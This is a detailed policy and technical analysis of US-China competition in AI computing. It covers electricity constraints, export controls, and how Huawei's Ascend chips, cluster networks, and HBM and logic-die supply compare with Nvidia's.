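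If Musk is right and American companies end up with chips they can't power, those chips still wouldn't reach China unless Washington allowed their export or smugglers moved them. American computing power would grow more slowly, but China would still have to make or obtain enough chips to catch up. The limit on American computing power would also rise over time, because new chips do more work per unit of electricity. By Blablová and Rahman's figures, Nvidia's 2024 B200 performs about 60% more 16-bit operations per joule than the H100, so a company that replaced H100s with B200s could get that much more computing power from the same power supply. Huang says scarce energy in the United States is why Nvidia works so hard on efficiency.

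The strong claim is therefore true only if American electricity supply grows slowly, better chips don't make up for that, and Chinese chip production rises very fast. The first condition is plausible. The third depends on the same manufacturing question that divides people over the weak claim.

Xie (2026), in *US-China AI war boils down to a contest over electricity*, reaches a similar conclusion. As AI models become interchangeable, he argues, customers will choose by price, which will depend on the output and cost of electricity. Present computing costs don't fit this argument well. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the building's power use. Running it continuously for five years at an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour would cost about $4,900, whereas Blablová and Rahman give the chip's original retail price as $44,000. Free electricity would save about a tenth of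 the combined cost. Xie's argument would be stronger if chips became much cheaper. For now, the availability of electricity probably matters more than its price, because a company that can't get a grid connection at all has a more serious problem than one that pays twice as much for power.

More cautious writers treat electricity as one advantage among several. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says that China's power buildout could help narrow the gap. Howard Yu, a business professor in Lausanne, told Al Jazeera's *China's secret weapon in AI race with US?* that AI is now an "electricity problem as much as a chip problem". He said the winners will own silicon, power contracts and cooling water, "in that order". A national surplus doesn't guarantee power where companies want to build. Anders Hove of the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies said in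 the same article that most Chinese data centres are still in and around the big eastern cities, which have power supply difficulties and have restricted new data centres.

### The case that self-reliance matters most

Beijing wants China to make its own chips. One argument is that this policy leaves China with less computing power now, because China turns down chips it could buy. Another is that American export controls make the policy succeed sooner.

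The main example of China turning down chips is the H20, which Washington allowed Nvidia to sell again in mid-2025 but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying. Huang joked at the CSIS event that Nvidia might be the first company "banned on both sides". If Washington approves a sale and Beijing prevents it, Beijing's decision limits supply. Rhodium Group agrees, describing Beijing as trying to forgo American chips to drive self-reliance.

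McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He argues that China was so short of computing power that any American chips would have helped, so Beijing was probably holding out for better ones. Nearly five months after allowing H20 sales again, Washington offered the far more capable H200. The timing fits McGuire's account, but it doesn't show that Beijing refused the H20 in order to get a better chip.

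Chinese companies' later purchases should help distinguish the two explanations. Beijing would let them buy H200s freely if it was only bargaining, but would keep limiting purchases if it was committed to self-reliance. The evidence so far is ambiguous. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that American regulators approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in its latest quarter came to $2.4 billion. That would be less than $2,700 a chip if it covered all the approved chips, so most of them must have been outside that quarter's sales. Reluctance in Beijing could explain this, but so could slow licensing, the conditions on each shipment or Nvidia's decision in November to stop shipping.

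The argument that the controls help Huawei goes like this:

1. Chinese companies would rather buy Nvidia's chips, because they are better and easier to program.
2. When they can't, they buy from Huawei and adapt their software to its chips.
3. The sales and the experience help Huawei improve, and later to export.
4. So the controls create the competitor that they were supposed to hold back.

Huang's favourite precedent is 5G mobile networks. At the CSIS event he said that policies meant to isolate Huawei had left it with "a billion phone users all to themselves", and that Huawei used that scale to sell abroad. He told Patel that the controls had already "accelerated their chip industry". Chinese commentators expect a lasting change too. Geopolitechs quotes the technology outlet Zimubang, which warned in 2025 that if China's market formed its own closed system of hardware and software, Nvidia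 could be shut out even after Washington relaxed the rules. Experts cited in another Global Times article, *Nvidia CEO's exit highlights mounting politicization of US tech* (Zhang, 2026), said that tighter controls could prompt more homegrown innovation.

Some of Huawei's statements go further. In August 2025 Tao Jingwen, a member of its board, said at a sales event for Huawei's cloud services that Chinese hardware companies led by Huawei should already be able to "largely overcome" the bottlenecks caused by the United States. That December, DeepSeek still described computing power as its biggest constraint, and its account is probably better evidence because it buys computing power rather than selling it.

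Huang's public position softened after a scandal over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities are investigating over chips that may have reached China. He lost his post in November 2026 and regained it 11 days later. Rhodium Group reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, had questioned the spying allegations behind the scandal and called Huang's removal a win for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies. In his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that America should get the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country, and he mentions neither Huawei nor energy. But EconoTimes had reported the day before that he still thought restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market.

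Huawei seems to lack chips rather than customers, which limits how much a captive market can help it. McGuire says the company can't meet domestic demand. If Huawei sells everything it makes, Nvidia's sales in China take few customers from it, and banning those sales wouldn't raise Huawei's output this year. More profit could pay for more factories, but those factories need tools that the controls also restrict.

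Huang's argument is strongest for software, which can improve without new factories. Each Chinese developer who has to make a model run on Ascend chips finds faults in CANN and writes code that others can use. Patel doubted that the effect would last, since Anthropic already runs its models on chips from several designers and other developers could do the same. He also pointed out that selling iPhones and Teslas in China had not stopped Chinese companies from making successful phones and electric cars. If customers can switch chips that easily, selling them Nvidia chips now would not keep them dependent on Nvidia either.

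China's policy of self-reliance predates the export controls. Blablová and Rahman note that a 2017 Chinese government plan named hardware as a weakness to overcome if China was to lead in AI by 2030, and large state investments followed. The controls, which came five years after the plan, probably added urgency and brought Chinese chipmakers more customers, but China would have built an AI chip industry without them, perhaps more slowly.

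Huang also argued at the CSIS event that China would soon catch up because its semiconductor industry was doubling every year, while the rest of the world's grew by 20% to 30%. Those figures cover the whole semiconductor industry, most of which has little to do with AI. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a Chinese company that only doubled its output each year would fall further behind.

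### Where the views are compatible

The claims that chips limit China today and that export controls hasten the switch to Chinese-made chips can both be true, because the first is about how much computing power China has and the second is about how fast its own chip production grows. An example with invented numbers shows how this works.

Suppose that without controls China would import 4 units of computing power every year and make 1 unit itself in the first year, with its own production growing by half each year. With controls, it imports nothing, but its own production doubles each year. In the first year China adds 1 unit instead of 5. In the fourth it adds 8 instead of 7.4, and it continues to add more each year than it would have without controls. If imports would also have grown by half each year, China does not add more under controls until the seventh year.

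In either case, someone who cares mainly about the next three years would favour the controls, while someone who cares mainly about the 2030s might oppose them. Anthropic's claim that the decisive period is short therefore matters a great deal to the policy argument. The result also depends on how much of the faster growth the controls cause. If China's production would have doubled every year anyway, blocking imports only reduces its computing power. Rhodium Group's modelling has a similar pattern. With strict enforcement, the growth of Chinese chip production becomes the main influence on the gap only towards 2030.

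Export controls on chips and on chipmaking tools also need separate arguments. Huang's point about captive markets supports selling finished chips to China, but not selling lithography machines to SMIC. Restricting those machines makes it harder for Huawei to exploit a protected market, so a person could consistently support selling H200s while withholding the tools.

Other combinations of these views are harder to reconcile. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accuses Huang of making many inconsistent claims, including that Nvidia's chips are far better and that China can make all the chips it needs. When Patel asked how both could be true, Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. The two claims are consistent if Huawei's chips are adequate but inferior. But in that case, selling Nvidia chips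 to China would increase its computing power, which Huang went on to accept: "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thinks that keeping Chinese developers on American technology is worth it. The disagreement is therefore about values and forecasts as well as chips.

### The factual questions

Much of the rest turns on seven questions that evidence can at least narrow:

| Question | Why it matters to the disagreement |
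|---|---|
| Is the gap in chip quality narrowing? | Blablová and Rahman thought so in July 2025. McGuire, writing after Huawei published its plans that September, expected it to widen. |
| How many chips can Huawei make? | Huang's case that energy makes up for weak chips requires a very large supply of them. |
| Who will run short of power? | The strong electricity claim needs a lasting American shortage and Chinese power in places where data centres can use it. |
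| How good is Huawei's software? | Chips that developers can't use well add little computing power, but a captive market could improve the software quickly. |
| How many foreign chips still reach Chinese companies? | Smuggling and renting weaken the controls, and also reduce the pressure to switch to Huawei. |
| Would Beijing let companies buy more if Washington allowed it? | If not, relaxing the controls would change less than either side expects. |
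| How fast will both countries' computing power grow to 2030? | The answer determines whether faster substitution could outweigh the lost imports in time to matter. |

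## How Huawei's chips and clusters compare with Nvidia's

Huawei has three main AI chips in 2026. The Ascend 910C is last year's model. The 950PR and 950DT use the same logic dies but different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT for decode and training. The speeds below are dense peaks, in trillions of operations a second.

| Chip | 8-bit speed | FP4 speed | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Price | First shipped |
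|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 1,500 | Unsupported | 128 | 3,200 | Over $16,300 | 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1,600 | Over $11,900 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4,000 | Over $37,000 | Autumn 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | Unsupported | 80 | 3,350 | $44,000 at launch | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | Unsupported | 141 | 4,800 | No reliable figure | 2024 |
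| Nvidia B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8,000 | About $40,000 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17,000 | 35,000 | 288 | 22,000 | No reliable figure | Late 2026 |

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the 950 specifications in the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025). The Huawei prices come from anonymous sources who spoke to Reuters in September 2026, and the B300 price is a rough figure from Epoch AI. The 8-bit speeds for the 910C and Rubin are approximate because they are calculated from Huawei's published comparisons. The 910C has no FP8 units and uses INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers.

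In 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 is a third slower than the chip it replaces. Huawei cut the area of the logic dies from about 1,330 square millimetres to about 800, probably so that more of them would work. But the 950 supports FP8 and FP4, and its links to other chips are 2.5 times as fast.

### Why the gaps in arithmetic and bandwidth differ

The 950DT has half the H100's FP8 speed, although the two chips contain about the same amount of logic silicon. The H100's single 814-square-millimetre die averages 98 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's process can fit up to 113 million in the same area, though real chips fall short of that maximum. A shortage of transistors therefore probably doesn't fully explain the gap. Xu said that Huawei gave more of the 950 to vector processing, which peak figures for matrix multiplication don't include. Epoch AI adds that the chip uses some of its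 area to make it easier to program. Clock speed and power limits may also contribute.

Like the H20, the 950DT combines slow arithmetic with fast memory. It apparently has four memory stacks to the H100's five, but its stacks are newer and each supplies about 1,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 670 for each of the H100's.

The B300 has two full-sized logic dies with about twice the 950's total area, and it is 4.5 times as fast in FP8. Nvidia also designed it to run FP4 three times as fast as FP8, while the 950 runs FP4 only twice as fast:

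4.5 × (3 ÷ 2) = 6.75

Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at FP4 calculations, but its memory bandwidth is only twice as high. The B300 has eight memory stacks, each about as fast as one of the 950DT's four.

For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example, processing a 2,000-token prompt at peak speed would take 280 milliseconds on a 950DT, 140 on an H100 and 62 on a B300. Fetching the parameters for each new token would take about 18 milliseconds on the 950DT, 21 on the H100 and 9 on the B300. On the 950PR, fetching would take 44 milliseconds, which is why Huawei recommends that chip for prefill.

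The 4.5-fold FP8 gap matters more for training, because FP4 is still too unstable for most developers to train with. The gaps are all wider with Rubin, which has 17 times the 950DT's speed in either format and 5.5 times its bandwidth.

### Performance per dollar

Epoch AI assumed that the 950DT would cost about $20,000, half the price of a B300. At those prices, the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT and the same bandwidth per dollar.

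The actual price seems to be much higher. Reuters reported that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, as high-bandwidth memory became scarcer. The 950PR's price has also risen. In March, RTHK's *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026) reported that it cost 50,000 to 70,000 yuan and that ByteDance and Alibaba planned to buy it. By September it cost more than 80,000 yuan.

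The new prices change the comparison considerably:

| Chip and price | 8-bit operations per second per dollar (billions) | FP4 operations per second per dollar (billions) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT at $20,000 (assumed) | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 950DT at $37,255 | 27 | 54 | 107 |
| 950PR at $11,900 | 84 | 168 | 134 |
| 910C at $16,400 | 92 | Unsupported | 195 |
| B300 at $40,000 | 113 | 338 | 200 |

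Per dollar, a B300 now offers 6.3 times as much FP4 arithmetic as a 950DT and 1.9 times as much bandwidth. These gaps are nearly as large as the gaps per chip because the two chips cost almost the same. They could be slightly larger, since 250,000 yuan is the bottom of the reported price range for the 950DT.

Huawei's cheaper chips compare better with Nvidia's on performance per dollar. Per dollar, the 910C almost matches the B300's memory bandwidth and comes within about 20% of its 8-bit arithmetic performance. Even the 950PR, with its slow memory, offers more bandwidth per dollar than the 950DT. But a buyer would need three 950PRs to exceed one 950DT's bandwidth, and these prices exclude the servers, network links and electricity needed to run them.

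Chinese companies can't normally buy a B300 legally, so the comparison shows how much more computing power an American company gets for its money, not a choice open to Chinese buyers.

### Huawei's larger systems

Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, so it connects more of them in one fast network. Nvidia's current rack has 72 chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, has 384 of its 910C chips, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD can have up to 8,192 of its 950DT chips. The totals below are calculated from the chip specifications, and link speeds are for one direction.

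| System | CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia B300 rack | Atlas 950 SuperPoD | Nvidia Rubin rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 8,192 | 72 |
| 8-bit speed (quadrillion operations/s) | 580 | 320 | 8,000 | 1,200 |
| FP4 speed (quadrillion operations/s) | Unsupported | 970 | 16,000 | 2,500 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | 21 | 1,150 | 21 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 580 | 33,000 | 1,600 |
| Link speed per chip (GB/s) | 400 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
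| Cabinets | 16 | 1 | 160 | 1 |

A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's article argued from totals like these that competition is moving from individual chips to whole systems. CloudMatrix 384 has 1.8 times the 8-bit speed of a B300 rack and about twice the memory bandwidth, but it uses more than five times as many chips and 16 times as many cabinets. The Nvidia rack also does more arithmetic per second for operators who can use FP4.

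Xu said that the Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's Rubin rack and 56.8 times as many processors, but the second figure counts the two dies in each Rubin chip separately. If each pair of dies counts as one chip, Huawei uses 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. An Nvidia customer could match the Atlas 950's computing power with seven racks, or about 500 chips. The Atlas 950 differs mainly in that all its chips share one fast network, whereas traffic between Nvidia's racks drops to 100 gigabytes a second per chip.

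### When every chip can reach every other at full speed

If the 72 chips in a B300 rack are split into two groups of 36, and every chip in one group sends data to a partner in the other at its full 900 gigabytes a second, the network has to carry 36 × 900 = 32,400 gigabytes a second between the groups. Nvidia's switches can do this however the chips are split, so software can place work on any chip in the rack without creating a bottleneck. Engineers call such a network non-blocking, and they call the capacity between two equal halves the bisection bandwidth.

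CloudMatrix 384 is also non-blocking. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, describes a system of 48 servers with eight AI chips each. Every server contains seven switch chips, each with 16 links to a second tier of 112 switch chips. Each second-tier chip has 48 ports, one for every server. The links leaving a server can carry as much traffic as the links inside it, so they don't form a bottleneck. The paper reports that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within one, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

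The two tiers contain 448 switch chips (336 + 112), more than the number of AI chips they connect. A system of 8,192 chips built the same way would have 1,024 servers, far more than a 48-port switch can connect, so it would need more tiers and many more optical links. Epoch AI says Huawei can't build a non-blocking network for thousands of chips.

Huawei uses a layered network for these larger systems. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, another Huawei paper, describe a design with four levels:

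1. Eight chips share a board, and each has a direct connection to the other seven.
2. Eight boards form a rack of 64 chips. Each chip also connects to the chip in the same position on every other board. It therefore has 14 direct neighbours, and it reaches the other 49 chips in the rack through one of them.
3. Sixteen racks, arranged four by four, form a pod of 1,024 chips. Each rack connects directly to the others in its row and column.
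4. Switches join eight pods, for a total of 8,192 chips.

The bandwidth available to each chip falls with distance. Each chip has 72 lanes, and by default only 16 of them lead out of the rack, which gives a rack 1,024 outgoing lanes. The direct links to six other racks use 768 of these (6 × 128), which seems to leave 256, or four per chip, for the switches between pods. If the Atlas 950 divides its links in the same way, a chip could send 1,000 gigabytes a second in total, but only about 220 beyond its rack and about 56 beyond its pod. It would then have less bandwidth between distant pods than an Nvidia chip has between racks.

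The finished product may be better than the paper's design. Xu described optical links between all the cabinets and 32 cabinets just for communications, while the paper's design relies on electrical cables between neighbouring racks. His headline figure of 16 petabytes a second isn't evidence of a faster network between pods. It is 8,192 chips multiplied by the 2 terabytes a second that each can send and receive, so it would be the same whatever the speed of that network.

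### Why a layered network can still work

Most of the data that chips exchange during training doesn't have to travel far. Liao and colleagues analysed this traffic for a Huawei model with two trillion parameters and found that about 97% came from splitting each layer of the model and splitting long texts between chips. Software can usually keep both kinds of traffic within a small group of neighbouring chips. Less than 2% came from combining the results from different batches of text, which involves chips that are far apart.

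Huawei then simulated training on 8,192 chips. The system with directly wired racks achieved 93% to 96% of the speed of a fully switched one, with 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. The network made up 20% of the hardware cost instead of 67%. Because there were fewer parts to fail, the estimated time between network failures was 98 hours instead of 14. These results suggest the layered design is a sensible engineering choice as well as a way around Huawei's limits.

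But they are simulations, which Huawei calibrated against prototype hardware. They compare two networks for the same Huawei chips, so they don't show how either would perform against Nvidia. The models tested also had at most 32 experts, far fewer than the leading Chinese models have.

### Models with many small experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Each of its expert layers sends each token to eight of 256 experts.

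This saves arithmetic, but it can waste memory bandwidth during decode. Suppose a single logic die held the whole model and was producing the next token for 96 users. Each token goes to 8 experts, so the 96 tokens would make 768 requests, an average of three for each expert. The die would have to read nearly every expert from memory but would do very little computation with each.

Zuo and colleagues instead spread the experts over 160 chips, or 320 dies, with one expert on each die. Of these dies, 288 hold copies of the 256 experts, and the other 32 hold an extra expert that processes every token. If each die serves 96 users and each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts, the system makes 320 × 96 × 8 = 245,760 requests. Each of the 288 dies then reads its expert once and uses it for about 850 tokens. This gives the arithmetic units more work for each read from memory, which partly makes up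 for each chip's limited memory bandwidth.

The drawback is the added communication, because every token has to travel to eight experts and back in each such layer. Each outgoing message is only about 7.5 kilobytes and takes about 20 nanoseconds to send at 400 gigabytes a second, so the delay in starting a transfer can matter more than the speed of the link. To reduce that delay, Huawei wrote software that bypasses the usual transfer hardware. Link speed still matters because each die may send 768 such messages per layer.

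CloudMatrix 384 suits these models well because all 160 chips fit inside its non-blocking network. It is less clear that the layered SuperPoD does. A rack of 64 chips has only 128 dies, so a system with one expert per die would span several racks. A token's eight experts could be in any of them, so much of the traffic would have to use the scarcer outgoing lanes. An operator could stay within a rack by putting two or three experts on each die, but would lose some of the benefit. Liao and colleagues also propose sending one copy of a token to a distant group of chips and duplicating it there. They say that their network efficiently supports models with very many experts, but they give no measurements.

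### What the test results show

Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on CloudMatrix 384 and measured 1,943 output tokens a second per chip, with each user waiting less than 50 milliseconds per token. DeepSeek had reported an average of 1,850 per chip on Nvidia's H800, which has about a third more 8-bit computing speed than Huawei's 910C. When the limit on waiting time was cut to 15 milliseconds, Huawei's figure fell to 538.

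This is good evidence that a well-designed cluster can get high performance from the 910C, but weaker evidence about Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek's average came from serving real users, whose requests vary in length and timing, while Huawei ran a controlled test. DeepSeek's servers also exchanged data at only 50 gigabytes a second per chip, an eighth of the speed in CloudMatrix. Nvidia's 72-chip racks have since removed much of that disadvantage. The earlier SemiAnalysis measurements were for a rack of B300s, which produced 1,920 or 9,228 tokens a second per chip, depending on the software. Huawei's result is about equal to the first figure and a fifth of the second, though the tests may have used different models and prompts.

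Xu gave only forecasts for the Atlas 950. He said it would train models 17 times as fast as the 384-chip system and produce answers 26.5 times as fast. It has 21 times as many chips, so by Huawei's own forecast, nearly all the improvement would come from the number of chips. The figures imply that each 950DT would be about 24% faster than a 910C at producing answers and 20% slower at training.

The largest version of the Atlas 950 may not be running yet. Huawei said in September that customers had installed over 1,000 of the 384-chip systems and that Ascend 950 systems had entered commercial use (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). It planned to offer the 950 systems through its cloud service in China from September 30 and abroad from November 30 (TechNode, *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud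 service*, 2026). But the Atlas 950 that Jin (2026) described in July in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* had 1,024 chips, and a 950DT cluster that opened in Shanghai in September holds up to 1,024 (ServerNews, *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, 2026). In the UB-Mesh design, 1,024 chips make up one pod, so these systems wouldn't test the links between pods.

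### What would settle the question

Connecting chips lets one job use more of them and can raise the share of peak speed that each chip achieves, but it doesn't add arithmetic units. As a hypothetical example, suppose Nvidia's systems achieve 40% of their peak in training and Huawei's achieve 30%. If a better network brought Huawei up to 40%, its computing power would rise by a third, but Nvidia's B300 would still be 4.5 times as fast per chip in FP8. Large clusters could therefore help a Chinese company train a bigger model or answer users faster, but they can't make up for a large national shortage of chips.

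How much they help is uncertain because Huawei has published few of the necessary measurements. Epoch AI notes that Huawei doesn't disclose the SuperPoD's bisection bandwidth or the bandwidth between pairs of chips. It also considers the results from production workloads insufficient to show that clusters overcome the weakness of the hardware. Huawei's paper *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) covers its commercial service on the older system, but that system has a non-blocking network, which makes it a poor guide to the layered one.

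These measurements would narrow the uncertainty most:

- **Bandwidth under load.** An engineer could have every chip in one half of an 8,192-chip system send data to the other half at once. Full speed would mean about 4,100 terabytes a second, while the division of lanes in the UB-Mesh paper would allow only about 230.
- **Training speed at different sizes.** If the same model trained on 64, 1,024 and 8,192 chips, a sharp fall in speed per chip at either step would show that the outer layers of the network were too slow.
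- **Serving speed against a current Nvidia rack.** An outside tester would need to run the same many-expert model on both, with the same prompts and the same limit on waiting time.
- **Time lost to failures.** A record of several weeks' training would show how often faults stopped the job and how much work it had to repeat.

DeepSeek could eventually supply some of this evidence. It reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, enough for about 20 full SuperPoDs, and it has published detailed performance figures for its Nvidia systems before.

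## How many AI chips Huawei and its suppliers can make

The 160,000 chips in DeepSeek's plan are half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei designs its Ascend chips but relies on other companies for most of the manufacturing, so the scarcest component limits output. In 2026 that is probably HBM, although half of the year's chips don't seem to use it.

### Logic dies

Huawei has had two sources of logic dies. One is the stock that TSMC made for Sophgo, the Chinese designer mentioned earlier. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought roughly $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Dylan Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, counts more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Each 910C uses two dies, so the stock was enough for at most about 1.45 million of them. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected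 the stock to run out within nine months.

The other source is SMIC, which makes Ascend dies on a 7-nanometre-class process using the repeated exposures described earlier. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, estimates they call conservative. Huawei is also equipping its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer.

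Patel and colleagues therefore argue that logic production is no longer the main constraint. They calculate that Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend and memory were unlimited, but about 300,000 with the HBM they expected China to produce. They also note that Chinese officials in trade talks asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not those on lithography tools or on access to TSMC. This is some evidence for their view, though negotiators may also ask for what they think they can get.

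### How yield falls with die size

The number of wafers says little without the yield. Suppose that fatal defects fall on a wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre. The share of dies of area A that escape them all is then:

yield = e^(−D × A)

Epoch AI works through an example using the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip with a die of 137 square millimetres. If 70% of these dies work, then:

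D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 ≈ 0.26 defects per square centimetre

The same defect rate ruins a much larger share of large dies than of small ones. The table shows its effect on the dies of Huawei's AI chips, and how many of these dies fit on a standard 300-millimetre wafer after losses at the edge.

| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield | Dies per wafer | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 70% | 459 | 321 |
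| Ascend 950 | 400 | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 18% | 80 | 14 |

Each Ascend chip needs two dies, so one wafer supplies enough for about 25 of the 950 or 7 of the 910C. The 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic, but a wafer of 950 dies provides more than twice as much computing power, about 12.7 H100e compared with 5.6. Huawei probably shrank its dies for this reason. TSMC, whose process is more mature, reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, but large dies became much more expensive once Huawei had to depend on SMIC.

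The 70% figure is an assumption, and the formula underestimates yields for large dies because real defects tend to cluster, leaving more dies untouched. Designers also include spare circuits so a die with one faulty block can still be sold. Nvidia's H100, for example, uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. SMIC's real yields for Ascend dies could therefore be well above 18% and 35%, and the smaller die's advantage could be somewhat less.

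Even at these low yields, SMIC has capacity to spare. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.07 million 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. If a fifth of packages fail, as Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascend chips, the 950s would need about 4,400 wafers a month. The 910Cs would need another 6,300 if none of their dies came from the TSMC stock. Together they would need about 10,700, roughly a fifth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity.

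Huawei executive Richard Yu said that China's advanced chip capacity cannot meet the demand for phone chips and AI chips at the same time, according to *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. But at the yields above, 50 million phone chips a year would take about 13,000 wafers a month, which should leave enough capacity for Ascend chips. Either SMIC's capacity or yields are lower than SemiAnalysis believes, or other products use much of the capacity, or Yu meant the number of chips Huawei would like to sell rather than the number it has memory for. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make fewer phone chips if necessary, since rival Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi can still use TSMC.

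### The memory stockpile

When the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced its HBM controls on December 2, 2024, it gave exporters until December 31 to comply fully. Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month, according to Patel and colleagues. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. A 910C needs eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so the stockpile could supply about 1.6 million 910Cs.

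Epoch AI estimates how much was left for 2026 by subtraction:

1. Huawei obtained 80% of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million.
2. In late 2024 and 2025 it made 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with eight. Those chips contain about 6.1 million stacks. With a fifth of packages failing, Huawei used up 7.6 million.
3. That left 2.8 million stacks, enough for 350,000 more 910Cs, of which 280,000 would work.

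Epoch AI then adds 150,000 chips because memory smuggled into China in 2025 would have let Huawei save some of the stockpile. This brings the estimate for 2026 to 430,000 910Cs, which would use up the stockpile.

Small errors in the inputs change this remainder a lot. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder falls from 280,000 to 150,000. At 90%, it rises to 410,000. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that customers had bought all the available 910Cs. This is consistent with a shrinking stockpile, but strong demand could also explain it.

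### China's own HBM

South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and the American company Micron control 97% of HBM wafer production, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. China's main hope of replacing them is CXMT, its largest DRAM maker. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT licensed many of its patents from what was left of Qimonda, a German manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2009.

CXMT has enough DRAM wafers, but turning DRAM into HBM is difficult. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at just over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and Epoch AI expects about 9% of its capacity to go to HBM in 2026. To make HBM, a manufacturer has to thin and stack the DRAM dies, etch thousands of vertical channels through each die, and fill the channels with metal. When SemiAnalysis published its analysis, CXMT had not yet installed the tools to convert its lines on a large scale.

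Stacking also increases losses, because one bad layer ruins the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of being good, 66% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks do. This may explain why Huawei lists a 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT as well as a 144-gigabyte one. Both have four stacks and the same bandwidth, but Epoch AI infers that the 96-gigabyte version has eight layers per stack instead of twelve. It thinks CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce eight-layer stacks, so it assumes that all 950DTs made in 2026 have 96 gigabytes.

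CXMT sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation that the H100 uses, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* later described production bottlenecks. By September 2026, CXMT had begun making the next generation, HBM3E, on a small scale and planned a large expansion in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Reportedly Hike Prices on HBM Costs* (2026), which relays a report by The Information.

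To estimate this year's output, Epoch AI starts from SemiAnalysis's figures for the wafers CXMT devotes to HBM, which rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of the HBM made from those wafers, plus everything from XMC, a Chinese memory maker with a tenth of CXMT's HBM output. That would give Huawei enough HBM for 240,000 950DTs.

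Timing affects the estimate more than the shares do. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, so the chips completed in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If CXMT increased its HBM production steadily from nothing in August 2025, it started about 100,000 wafers in that period. Multiplying 30,000 wafers a month by 12 would give 360,000. Epoch AI says that the gradual increase and the five-month delay together cut its estimate of Huawei's output with domestic HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

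### Huawei's lower-cost memory

At the start of 2026, CXMT could not make enough HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips, but it was already making plenty of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory common in phones and laptops. Epoch AI thinks this is why Huawei split the 950 into two versions. The 950PR, which went into mass production in the first quarter, is for prefill, which needs less bandwidth, so it could use LPDDR and Huawei could keep scarce HBM for the 950DT.

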